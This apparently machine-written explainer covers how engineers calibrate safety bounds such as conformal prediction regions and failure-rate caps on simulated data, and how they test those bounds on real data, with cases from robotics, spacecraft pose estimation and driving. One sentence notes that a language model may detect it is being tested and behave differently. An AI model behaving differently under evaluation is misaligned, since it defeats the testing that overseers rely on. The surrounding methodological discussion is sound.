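# Calibrating safety bounds on simulated or synthetic data, and showing that they hold in the field

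## State what the bound claims and where simulated data enter it

A safety bound is a number with a stated confidence. It may cap how often a delivery robot hits something, or mark out a region around an estimated position that holds the true position 90% of the time. Engineers calibrate the bound by computing it from a calibration set of labelled examples, for which they know the right answer or the outcome. Where real examples are scarce, they often use synthetic data. These may be simulated, by running a model of the world such as a physics engine, a renderer or a simulated user, or generated, by sampling from a generative model trained on existing data. The arithmetic is the same for real and synthetic data, but it doesn't establish that the bound holds outside the simulator, and regulators have started to ask about this. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for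 driverless vehicles* (2026), the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, which a UN vehicle-standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026, require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet credibility criteria and to keep monitoring performance after deployment.

### Why real labels are missing

A spacecraft sent to repair or remove a dead satellite has to estimate the satellite's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images, and an undetected error can lead to an unsafe manoeuvre. Engineers need images labelled with the true pose to calibrate an error region for that estimate. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) point out in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* that reliable labels exist only for rendered images, but the spacecraft has to estimate pose from real ones.

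There are too few records of car crashes, and nobody wants to cause more crashes to collect data. Showing that a driverless car is safe by driving it would take millions or billions of miles, so the industry prefers to test chosen dangerous scenarios, typically in simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this practice still lacks a rigorous way to turn its results into a statement about risk on the road.

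An unreleased model has no field record. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, work around this at OpenAI by taking the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. When the model is an agent that edits files and sends network requests, a trial on live systems could cause the harm it was meant to forecast.

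Sometimes researchers use simulated data only because real trials take so much work. Someone has to reset the table and record the result after each trial of a robot arm, so most research studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*).

### A cap on a rate, or a region for the next case

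It helps to write the bound out as a full sentence before computing anything, because "guarantee" is used for two quite different claims.

The bound "with 95% confidence, the robot fails on at most 4% of trips in this town" limits the robot's average failure rate over trips. That rate is fixed but unknown. The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure that computes the limit. If the engineers drew a fresh set of test trips many times and recomputed the limit for each set, the limit would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions.

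The other claim is about the next case: "the region around this estimate contains the true position with probability at least 90%." Here the region changes from case to case, and the claim is about coverage, the share of cases in which the region contains the true answer.

The difference matters when data are few. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a driver-warning system and 30 recorded dangerous situations. Suppose the system raises the alarm in all 30. A system that misses 5% of dangers would also catch all 30 about 21% of the time (0.95^30), so the clean record cannot support a 5% cap on the miss rate with high confidence. Yet the same 30 situations, or even about 20, are enough to set an alarm threshold such that the next dangerous situation has at most a 5% chance of passing without an alert.

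This is a weaker guarantee, and it suits some users better than others. Luo and colleagues note that the misses may be correlated, so that one makes another more likely. This matters little to a driver who meets a single such emergency in a lifetime. The operator of a large fleet might see several misses at once, and would have good reason to want the cap on the miss rate as well.

### Split conformal prediction

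Split conformal prediction is the usual way to obtain a region with stated coverage. It works with any prediction model, good or bad, and takes four steps.

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose a score (in full, a nonconformity score), a number that says how badly a prediction fits the true answer, and compute it for every calibration case. For a distance estimate, the score could be the absolute error in centimetres.
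3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the tolerated share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new case, put into the region every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 14 centimetres, the region for each new estimate is that estimate plus or minus 14 centimetres.

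With the new case's score added to the other 99, there are 100 scores. If nothing sets the new case apart from the old ones, its unknown score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The region contains the truth exactly when that score is among the 90 smallest, so the coverage is 90%, leaving ties aside. The formula uses n + 1 rather than n because it counts the new case. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

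The argument uses no property of the model and assumes no particular shape for its errors. It relies entirely on the condition that "nothing sets the new case apart". This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that the calibration cases and the new case could be put in any order without changing their joint distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that exchangeability is weaker than the common assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Luo and colleagues give an example from driving, where several snippets from one journey are not independent of each other, but each one alone can still be exchangeable with a calibration set of snippets from many other journeys.

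Even when exchangeability holds, 90% coverage is only an average, taken over all cases and over calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the example of a population in which nine people in ten belong to group A and the rest to group B. Regions that always succeed for A and never for B have 90% coverage. The threshold from any one calibration set gives coverage somewhat above or below 90% by chance, and Angelopoulos and Bates show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration cases, the true coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. With 99, its standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a true coverage of 85% would not be very surprising.

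If the calibration cases come from a renderer and the new case comes from a real camera, the new case differs from the others in its source, and the rank argument no longer applies. Coverage is then the share of real scores that fall below a threshold computed from simulated ones. If the model errs more on real images, as it usually does when it has trained on rendered ones, the threshold is too small and coverage falls below 90%. Chenni and colleagues, who measured such a loss on real images, call the failure silent because the regions keep a plausible size and shape and nothing in the output reveals the problem.

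However, the simulated images affect the argument only through the model's scores on them. Even a crude renderer does not harm coverage if the model's errors on its images are distributed like its errors on real ones. If the distributions differ, coverage can fail even when the simulated images look realistic.

### Four uses of simulated data

The simplest way to use simulated data is to calibrate on it alone, treating the simulated cases as if they were real. This needs no labelled real data, but the whole bound then depends on the simulator. Williams and colleagues do the equivalent when forecasting a rate. They use the share of bad replies in their simulated deployment directly as the forecast for the released model.

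A more cautious engineer calibrates on simulation and adds a margin. If there is reason to believe that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most one percentage point, then a 3% bound on the simulated failure rate becomes a 4% bound in the field. Justifying that margin is the hard part, and it requires either real data or an argument about the physics.

When engineers can run some real trials, they can use them to correct the simulated results. They run a modest number of paired trials, each testing the same case once in reality and once in simulation. The average of the real outcomes minus the simulated ones estimates how far off the simulator is, and they add it to the result of a much larger simulated batch. Badithela and colleagues base their robot evaluation on this method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference.

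Generated data can also supplement a small real calibration set. In split conformal prediction with α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 real cases, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, so the only region with the promised coverage is one that contains every possible answer. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses a large pool of synthetic examples to get a usable threshold from as few as 15 real ones. The method guarantees a minimum level of coverage, whatever the quality of the synthetic examples.

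The four uses of simulated data differ in how a poor simulator affects the bound. A bound calibrated on simulation alone will be wrong, and one with an added margin will be wrong whenever the gap between simulation and the field exceeds the margin. Paired trials and a real calibration set base the guarantee on real data, so a poor simulator mostly reduces precision, either by widening the interval or by moving coverage further from its target while keeping it above the guaranteed minimum. These two uses are therefore safer for anyone who can get real cases, provided those cases are a fair sample of the field.

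### A delivery robot

The calculations use an invented example. A company wants to run a delivery robot on the pavements of one town and state an upper bound on its failure rate. A trip fails if the robot touches anything it should not, such as a litter bin or a pedestrian, before it reaches the customer's door. Each trip's outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The company draws 10,100 trips at random from the orders it expects to serve and simulates all of them. It also drives a random 100 of these trips in the real world. This gives it 100 paired trials, each with a real and a simulated outcome, and 10,000 trips with only a simulated outcome.

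### What "representative" has to mean

Any bound that uses simulated data depends on a representativeness claim, which is that the calibration data represent field conditions well enough for the bound to hold there. People often make this claim as a single statement, such as "the simulator is realistic", which is hard to check. Dividing the claim into four parts is better because each part can fail while the other three hold.

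Test cases must occur as often as they do in the field. Zhao and colleagues define a vehicle's failure rate as the sum, over all scenario types, of the probability of failure in each type times how often that type comes up in operation. If a car fails at 10% of icy junctions and in 0.1% of everything else, and icy junctions make up 1% of its driving, it fails about 0.2% of the time. If testers devote half their runs to icy junctions because the interesting faults occur there, they will see a failure rate of about 5%. Their test may be excellent for finding faults, but its raw failure rate depends on how they divided the runs, so it doesn't estimate the failure rate in the field. The company with the robot avoids this problem by drawing its trips at random from expected orders, to the extent that its expectations are right.

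The system must also respond in testing as it would in the field. For robots, the usual causes of a mismatch are friction, contact and lighting. A language model may infer that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors in their forecasts came mostly from mismatches between their replay environment and the live product, and much less from changes in what users asked.

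Simulated outcomes must be scored as they would be in the field. The robot's simulator registers every contact, even slight ones, but an employee watching footage from the street may miss a brushed hedge. The two failure rates would then differ even if the simulated robot moved exactly like the real one. Some outcomes are judgements, such as whether a chatbot's reply was deceptive. Williams and colleagues use another model to grade these, and they caution that its measurements may be imperfect.

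These conditions must also keep holding after deployment, as roadworks appear, software updates change the automated driver, and users find new uses for a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues therefore make monitoring after deployment a separate step in their procedure, and they check the simulator again if the new data don't match it.

The stated confidence does not cover any of the four parts. A bound calibrated on simulation alone at 95% confidence has a 95% success rate assuming the simulator is representative, and the calculation does not account for the chance that it is not.

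### More runs do not remove bias

A simulated estimate can differ from the real failure rate because of sampling error and simulator bias, and adding runs reduces only the sampling error. Sampling error is the difference between the failure rate in the completed runs and the rate the simulator would show over endless runs. Simulator bias is the difference between that endless-run rate and the real one. Going from 10,000 independent runs to a million cuts the typical sampling error to a tenth but doesn't change the bias, which only a better simulator would reduce.

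Zhao and colleagues work through a case with made-up numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25%. The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, and these data don't provide it. Doubling the number of simulated runs doesn't solve the problem, but improving the simulator does. The testers then scale up to 50,000 simulated runs and get a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval is fine for the near-miss rate in the simulator, but quoting it as the rate on the road would ignore the 500 road scenarios, whose estimate is higher and more than ten times as uncertain.

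The same is true of a prediction region. Calibrating on a million rendered images sets the threshold almost exactly at the value that covers 90% of rendered images, but coverage on real images is the share of real scores below that threshold, which may not be 90%.

For the delivery robot, the 10,000 extra trips can make the estimate of the simulated failure rate more precise, but only the 100 pairs provide direct evidence about bias. The strength of that evidence depends on how common failures are. If the robot fails on one real trip in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that 100 real trips will include no failures, and a simulator in which the robot never fails would then match them perfectly.

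## Test a simulation-only calibration on real data

Engineers can check a threshold calibrated only in simulation by applying it to some labelled real cases and counting how many of the resulting regions contain the truth. Many studies skip this step. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), for example, derives force thresholds for robot tasks in simulation and leaves open whether they carry over to a real robot. Researchers who have run the check have found anything from no loss of coverage to a nearly total loss, sometimes within one experiment.

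### The most coverage a simulated threshold can lose

Suppose engineers set a threshold τ using simulated scores. Let F_sim(v) be the share of simulated scores at or below v, and F_real(v) the same share for real scores. The threshold covers F_sim(τ) of simulated cases and F_real(τ) of real ones, so the loss of coverage is F_sim(τ) − F_real(τ).

On a graph of the two cumulative curves, this is the vertical gap between them at τ. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap anywhere along the curves, so the loss cannot exceed it. The total variation distance compares the probabilities of all possible events, including those of the form "the score is at most v", so it is never smaller than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. In one line:

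loss of coverage ≤ Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance ≤ total variation distance

With a finite calibration set, τ varies by chance, but averaged over calibration sets it covers at least 1 − α of simulated cases, by the rank argument for split conformal prediction. Average coverage in the field is therefore at least 1 − α minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest possible gap between simulated and real coverage. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove this bound for independent, continuous scores in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*. If the distance is 0.05, a nominal 90% region covers at least 85% of real cases on average.

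An earlier bound, from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), subtracts up to twice the total variation distance between the scores and can be far too pessimistic. For example, real errors might be spread evenly between 0 and 100 centimetres, and a simulator might reproduce that distribution but round each error to the nearest centimetre. The error is then a whole number of centimetres with probability 1 in simulation and 0 in reality, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.005, and the true loss of coverage is at most half a percentage point.

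The delivery robot's outcomes are only 0 or 1, so both distances equal the simulator bias, which is the difference between the real and simulated failure rates.

The inequality depends only on the scores, so even a crude renderer can give a valid threshold. Barber and colleagues stress this because the distance between two sets of scores is never larger than the distance between the underlying data and may be much smaller.

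Neither distance shows whether coverage will rise or fall on real data. If real cases are easier than simulated ones, the regions will contain the true value more often than intended. Barber and colleagues note that nobody can tell the direction in advance without further assumptions, such as that a network trained on renderings does worse on photographs.

### A keypoint estimator on real photographs

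Two studies from November 2026 tested simulation-only calibration on SPEED+, a public dataset of labelled images of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission. It has 59,960 rendered images and 9,531 photographs. The photographs show a mock-up in a Stanford University laboratory, which Park and D'Amico (2022) describe in *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation*. In 6,740 photographs, the light is diffuse, like sunlight reflected from Earth. In the other 2,791, a lamp imitates direct sun, with strong reflections and lens flare. Labelled photographs from orbit are far scarcer, and *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024) reports tests on just 25 from the PRISMA flight.

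Chenni and colleagues used a method from Yang and Pavone's *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (2023). For each of 11 known points on the satellite, called keypoints, a neural network outputs a heatmap, which gives every pixel a probability of being the keypoint's location. The method takes the most probable pixel, measures its distance from the true location, and multiplies that distance by the pixel's probability. The largest of the 11 products is the image's score, so an image scores highest when the network gives a high probability to a pixel far from the true location.

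Split conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold τ. On a new image, each keypoint gets a disk centered on its most probable pixel, with a radius of τ divided by that pixel's probability. The pose set consists of every position and orientation that places all 11 keypoints inside their disks. It contains the true pose exactly when all 11 disks contain their true keypoints, so the guarantee for the disks also holds for the pose set.

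Chenni and colleagues trained the network and set the threshold on rendered images, then tested it on all the photographs. The pose set for an image can include the true pose, be empty, or contain only wrong poses. An empty set means that no single pose fits all 11 disks, and the spacecraft can take this as a warning to distrust the estimate. A set that contains only wrong poses is a silent miss.

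| Light | Stated coverage | True pose covered | Empty set | Silent miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | 90% | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Diffuse | 80% | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| Diffuse | 70% | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| Harsh | 90% | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Harsh | 80% | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| Harsh | 70% | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

Coverage alone doesn't show how often a spacecraft would use a wrong pose set. Suppose it uses every set that isn't empty. At a stated coverage of 90%, 9% of the sets it uses under diffuse light exclude the true pose, as do 22% under harsh light. Under harsh light, fewer sets are both nonempty and wrong at a stated 70% than at 80%, but only because so many are empty, and almost 95% of the remaining sets at 70% exclude the true pose.

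At a stated level of 95%, however, the same calibration held, with coverage of 96.6% under diffuse light and 96.8% under harsh light. A team that tested only at 95% would have concluded that its simulated calibration transferred well.

The cumulative curves show why this happens. Under harsh light, coverage rises from 1.5% at the simulated 70% threshold to 96.8% at the 95% threshold, so about 95% of the real scores lie between those thresholds, compared with only 25% of the simulated ones. Most photographs score worse than a typical rendering, but the renderings include enough bad failures to push the 95% threshold above nearly all the photographs' scores. The gap between the curves is close to 70 percentage points at the 70% threshold and less than 2 points at the 95% threshold.

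So a single distance is a poor predictor of coverage at a particular level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance here is at least 0.68, so the inequality guarantees no more than 22% coverage at a stated 90%, whereas Chenni and colleagues measured 66%. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that total variation distance ignores where along the scale the scores differ. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which adds up the gap over the whole scale. The simplest way to check a finished system is to test it at the exact level it will use, and to test it again if that level changes.

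### A simpler estimator, with much larger losses

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, ran the check on the same photographs with a network that outputs position and orientation directly. Dolgov started from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ordinary photographs. In one version, Dolgov trained only a small addition on top of this network, and in the other, Dolgov also retrained the network's last stage. Dolgov trained each version with and without augmentation (random changes to the brightness, contrast, blur and glare of the training images), using three random seeds for each of the four combinations. No real image influenced this training or the choice of model.

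The score for orientation was the angle between the estimated and true orientations, so the region is a cone around the estimate with the same half-angle for every image. Dolgov set the half-angle for nominal 90% coverage on 1,000 fresh rendered images and checked it on another 1,000.

| Estimator | Cone half-angle | Coverage, rendered | Coverage, diffuse light | Coverage, harsh light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
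| Frozen | 124–132° | 88.7–90.0% | 63.6–71.0% | 53.4–59.1% |
| Frozen, augmented | 136–138° | 88.7–91.1% | 75.1–76.3% | 69.8–71.0% |
| Last stage retrained | 26–31° | 88.8–89.7% | 21.5–26.7% | 9.0–12.9% |
| Last stage retrained, augmented | 28–33° | 91.1–91.4% | 32.6–38.0% | 12.6–15.4% |

The rendered column is a control. Coverage stayed near 90% on fresh renderings, so a calibration mistake is unlikely, and the loss of coverage on photographs probably comes from the change in image source. With the last stage retrained, a nominal 90% cone contained the true orientation in only 9–15% of photographs under harsh light and 21–38% under diffuse light.

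The frozen networks' cones are nearly useless, even though these networks seem to do better. With half-angles of 124 to 138 degrees, the cones include 42–56% of all possible orientations, so a random guess would often be covered too. Any report of coverage should also give the size of the region.

Retraining the last stage made the estimates more accurate everywhere but made coverage on photographs much worse. Without augmentation, the average orientation error fell from about 60 to 18 degrees on renderings and from 115 to 88 degrees under harsh light. Because the cone is calibrated on the renderings, it shrank by a factor of more than four, while the errors under harsh light fell by only about a quarter. A team that improves and recalibrates its model on simulated data can therefore lose coverage in the field with each improvement.

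Dolgov's results also show that visual likeness between renderings and photographs is a poor guide to whether a calibration will hold on real data. With the same renderings and photographs, coverage under harsh light ranged from 9% to 85%, depending on the estimator. The 85% came from an early frozen version whose cones were so wide that they included about four-fifths of all orientations.

Dolgov also found that coverage for position was much lower for distant targets. With the last stage retrained and no augmentation, the nominal 90% region covered 58% of the nearest fifth of targets under harsh light and 0.1% of the farthest fifth. The network placed distant targets much too close. A spacecraft starts its approach from far away, so the overall figure of 14–18% would overstate coverage at that stage.

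### Why the two studies disagree

Under harsh light, Chenni and colleagues measured 66% coverage against a stated 90%. Dolgov, who used sharper cones, measured only 9–15% against the same stated level. Both used the same renderings and photographs.

Part of the difference probably comes from the score. Dolgov's cone has the same angle whether the image is clear or affected by glare. Chenni and colleagues divide the threshold by the network's probability, so the disks grow when the heatmap is spread out. If harsh light spreads out the heatmaps, the regions widen without recalibration.

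The estimators also differ greatly in accuracy. The pose that Chenni and colleagues compute from each set had a median orientation error of less than 3 degrees on the photographs. Dolgov's retrained networks were off by 57 to 88 degrees on average, compared with about 126 degrees for random guessing, and Dolgov describes them as a diagnostic baseline, not something to navigate by. No calibration method can produce a useful region from errors that large. To reach 90% coverage under harsh light, the cone of the network without augmentation would have to widen to about 160 degrees and take in 78% of all orientations.

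The size of the region relative to those errors also matters, and it depends on how the model fails in simulation. The keypoint network's scores on renderings have a long upper tail, which makes its thresholds large at high coverage levels and too small at low ones. At a stated coverage of 70%, its actual coverage under harsh light was 1.5%, so we can't conclude that keypoint methods are safe to calibrate on renderings.

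Nobody has run one study's score on the other's estimator, so how much each factor contributes is unknown. A loss measured on one system does not predict the loss on another, even when both use the same simulator.

### Calibrating on translated images

Chenni and colleagues also tried a fix that needs no labelled photographs. They used a generative model to make the rendered calibration images look like photographs, a technique called image translation. The satellite's pose depends on the image's geometry, not its lighting or texture, so the original label should still be correct. They then computed the scores on the translated images and set the threshold as before, leaving the keypoint network unchanged.

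They trained each of two translation models, CycleGAN and DUNIT, separately for diffuse and harsh light. At a stated level of 90%, coverage rose to between 92.4% and 93.6% across both models and both kinds of light. Silent misses fell to between 1.3% and 3.3% of images for stated levels from 70% to 90%, and most of the remaining failures produced an empty set. Coverage was almost the same with either model, so the choice between them seems to matter little.

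The regions became much larger. In Chenni and colleagues' example photographs, the median disk radius at a stated coverage of 90% grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The pose computed from the set also became less accurate, because the method averages over poses sampled from the disks. Under diffuse light, the median position error rose from about 3 centimetres to 11 or 12. At a stated coverage of 70%, the disks were smaller and most of the lost accuracy returned, while actual coverage was still about 92% under diffuse light and 88% under harsh light. Chenni and colleagues therefore suggest stating a moderate level and relying on actual coverage to exceed it.

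That surplus is a sign that the translated scores do not match the real ones closely. Coverage of 92% at a stated 70% means that the two cumulative curves are still at least 22 percentage points apart at their widest. The repair worked at 90% because the mismatch was in the safe direction, with translated images generally harder for the network than photographs. The translated images may be harder because the harsh-light translations overexpose parts of the satellite and hide some keypoints.

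At a stated 95%, however, calibrating on CycleGAN-translated images gave slightly too little coverage (94.5% and 93.7%), while untranslated renderings had given almost 97%. On roughly 6% of the photographs, the network failed so badly that their scores exceeded every threshold from the translated images. A mission that needed 95% coverage would have done slightly better without the translation.

The method assumes that the translation preserves geometry. If it moved an antenna by a few pixels, the label would be wrong. In the examples that Chenni and colleagues inspected, the silhouette and antennas stayed in place. The method also needs unlabelled real images taken under mission conditions. In the experiment, these came from the same set of photographs as the test images, which the researchers acknowledge is a favourable setting. A real mission might have only photographs from a ground facility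 until the spacecraft arrives, and lighting missing from those photographs could bring the loss back.

Chenni and colleagues call their result empirical and claim no guarantee. The coverage inequality would provide one if they knew the distance between the translated and real scores, but computing real scores requires labelled photographs. They tested one network on one dataset, whose photographs show a mock-up rather than a satellite in orbit. The 25 labelled flight images could reveal a drop in coverage to 15%, but it would be hard to tell 80% from 90% with so few.

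### Adapting the network, or using real labels

Unlabelled photographs can also be used to adjust the network instead of the threshold, which Dolgov tried with a standard test-time adaptation technique. Some layers of the network rescale their signals using averages and variances learned from the training images. Dolgov recomputed these for the retrained last stage from half of the photographs, then tested on the other half. The average orientation error fell for every network, by about 5 degrees under diffuse light and 9 degrees under harsh light. However, coverage at a nominal 90% reached only 24–40% under diffuse light and 11–20% under harsh light, because the cone's width was still the one set on the rendered images. A drop in average error therefore does not show that a bound has recovered.

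Researchers who have labelled real cases can recalibrate on them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction*, for software that identifies a crystal from its X-ray pattern and predicts its formation energy, a measure of its stability. They first calibrated a nominal 90% interval on structures from a computational database. The interval covered 81.1% of 127 held-out real mineral samples. After they recalibrated on 49 other real samples, coverage on the same 127 rose to 95.3%, somewhat above the 90% target.

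Before that, they had tried the database interval on a development set of 97 real samples, where it covered only 54.6%. This set included cases in which an earlier step of the analysis had visibly failed. Among the 64 samples that passed the software's checks, it covered 78.1%, close to the later 81.1%. Excluding the samples that failed the checks thus raised the measured coverage by more than 20 percentage points. Anyone running this check should decide which real cases to count before looking at the results, and those cases should match the ones in which the system will rely on the bound.

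## Measure the gap between simulated and real outcomes

Engineers can measure the sim-to-real gap for a single simulated threshold by counting how many real cases it covers. They often want a measure with wider uses, such as comparing simulators or setting a margin on a failure rate. Many such measures exist, but few concern failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found that 107 reported measures of sensor data or perception, while 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Only eight gave pass/fail or disengagement rates. This shortage matters because a measure supports a bound only to the extent that it captures the outcome the bound describes.

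### Distances between images

Most distances between sets of images start with a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) fits one bell-shaped distribution to the features of the real images and another to those of the synthetic images, then compares their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_syn‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_syn − 2(Σ_real Σ_syn)^½)

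The first term measures how far apart the centres are, and the second how much the spreads and shapes differ.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two images' features are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two real images, plus the average between two synthetic images, minus twice the average between a real and a synthetic image. Researchers call the squared MMD the kernel inception distance when they compute it on the same kind of features as FID. *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (2026) describes it as more reliable than FID when there are few images.

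Neither distance gives a bound on a failure rate. FID is not a probability and has no maximum, so a value of 30 can't be converted into percentage points of failure. It also compares only means and covariances, and failures often come from rare images that hardly affect either. Suppose 1% of the delivery robot's trips pass a glass door, the robot hits the door every time, and the renderer leaves out glass doors. FID would barely change, but the real failure rate would be about a percentage point above the simulated one.

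The difference between a function's averages on real and synthetic data is at most the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) times the function's norm, which roughly measures how sharply the function varies. But a failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so its norm may be infinite, and nobody knows how to compute it for a robot on a pavement.

Image distances can still rule out a bad dataset. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 face-recognition models on 12 synthetic datasets and seven real ones. The synthetic datasets with the highest FID ranked the models poorly. Among the better datasets, though, FID was a poor guide to how well they ranked the models. CemiFace had a lower FID than Vec2Face (26–58 against 52–92, depending on the real dataset), but its rankings agreed less well with the real ones (an average rank correlation of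 0.65 against 0.87). The paper concludes that a low FID is necessary but not sufficient. Even a perfect ranking would not show that a model has the same error rate on synthetic faces as on real ones.

### Agreement between the system's outputs

A more direct check is to run the perception system on real and synthetic versions of the same scene and compare its outputs. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) does this with three object detectors, because image-quality scores don't show whether a detector produces similar outputs for both images.

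Matching detections do not guarantee matching outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that a sensor discrepancy may change the car's behaviour, which may change the test verdict, and they want evidence for each step. Better images may not change the behaviour, but a small timing error can reverse the verdict on a car that only just brakes in time.

A system can also give the same output to real and synthetic versions of a scene for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested for this in three driving networks: one that predicts the steering angle and two that mark the drivable area and lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount and mapped where in the image the change fell. They compared the maps for the real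 and synthetic versions. On 60 image pairs from two scenes held out of the image generators' training, agreement between outputs was almost uncorrelated with the distance between maps (rank correlations from −0.07 to −0.02).

This doesn't invalidate a bound for cases like those tested, because the bound depends on what the system does and not on why, but the bound may not hold under new conditions. For example, a network that steers by lane markings in photographs and by the skyline in renderings may give matching outputs until fog hides the skyline. However, the maps are uncertain. For two of the three networks, two ways of computing the maps disagreed about which image generator was best, and Safaei and colleagues did not test whether mismatched maps predict failures.

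### A worked case with artificial rain

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, checked both how closely artificial rain physically resembled natural rain and how sensors responded to it. They sprayed real water from nozzles above a test track, but a sensor may not respond to this as it would to natural rain, and users of software simulators face the same problem.

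The setting on a rain facility's control panel is a poor guide to the rain it produces. At one facility, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. Xia and colleagues kept their own facility at its drizzle setting and measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. They scored the realism of the rain along six paths through the area by comparing the drops' sizes and speeds with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, and estimated which natural intensity each path best represented. The estimates for that single setting ranged from 5.5 to 13.2 millimetres per hour.

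They then pointed a lidar (a laser scanner) at a dummy 20 metres away and compared the readings with recordings from natural rain, made with the same model of lidar and the same kind of dummy. On the path with the most realistic drops, which scored 0.69 for realism, the lidar received far more points from the dummy than it does in natural rain of that intensity, so a test on this path would probably be too easy. The two paths that the researchers recommend scored only 0.43 and 0.46, but the lidar readings on them were closer to those from natural rain.

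The study supports choosing a path by sensor response as well as physical likeness, but it does not provide a safety bound. A bound on missed pedestrians, for example, would require counting how many were missed. The study instead reports results such as 11.5 ± 0.3 millimetres per hour, where 0.3 is a standard error multiplied by penalties whose weights the researchers chose, so the interval has no stated coverage. Xia and colleagues also used the lidar readings in ranking the paths, and they acknowledge that validating the ranking with the same readings would be circular.

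### How well real cases reveal the distance between scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between simulated and real scores enters a bound directly, because the coverage lost in the field cannot exceed it. Simulated scores are cheap, so engineers can trace the simulated curve almost exactly. The real curve has to come from n labelled real cases, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far off it can be. If the cases are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the curve drawn from them lies everywhere within

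√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true one. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the limit is about 0.136 for n = 100 and 0.043 for n = 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many cases, and reaching 0.02 takes about 4,600. For the 25 labelled photographs of the Tango satellite in orbit, it is 0.27.

Suppose engineers measure a distance of 0.05 using 100 real cases. They can be 95% confident that the true distance is at most 0.186, so a region calibrated in simulation for 90% coverage is guaranteed to cover only about 71% of real cases.

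The limit is this wide because it holds for the whole curve at once. Engineers who have already fixed their threshold need to estimate only the share of real cases it covers. If it covers 90 of 100 real cases, the exact binomial bound puts the true coverage above 83% with 95% confidence.

### Agreement case by case

Robotics researchers often use a correlation to summarise how well simulated success rates match real ones. *ReVeal* (2026) reports correlations of 0.77, 0.85 and 0.96 for three ways of reconstructing a robot's workspace in simulation. A high correlation helps in choosing between robots, but it doesn't show how large a safety margin needs to be, because a simulator whose success rates were all 20 percentage points too high would still have a correlation of 1. The average absolute difference, which *ReVeal* also uses, would be 20 percentage points in that case.

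A simulator and a street trial can have the same failure rate even when different trips fail in each. For example, both might have four failures in 100 trips. If the same four trips fail in both, the simulator probably reproduces whatever makes the robot fail. If the trips are different, the simulator missed four real failures and predicted four that didn't happen. Those errors cancel out in the overall rate, but they may not in another town. Paired trials can separate the two cases because they record both the simulated and the real outcome of each trip.

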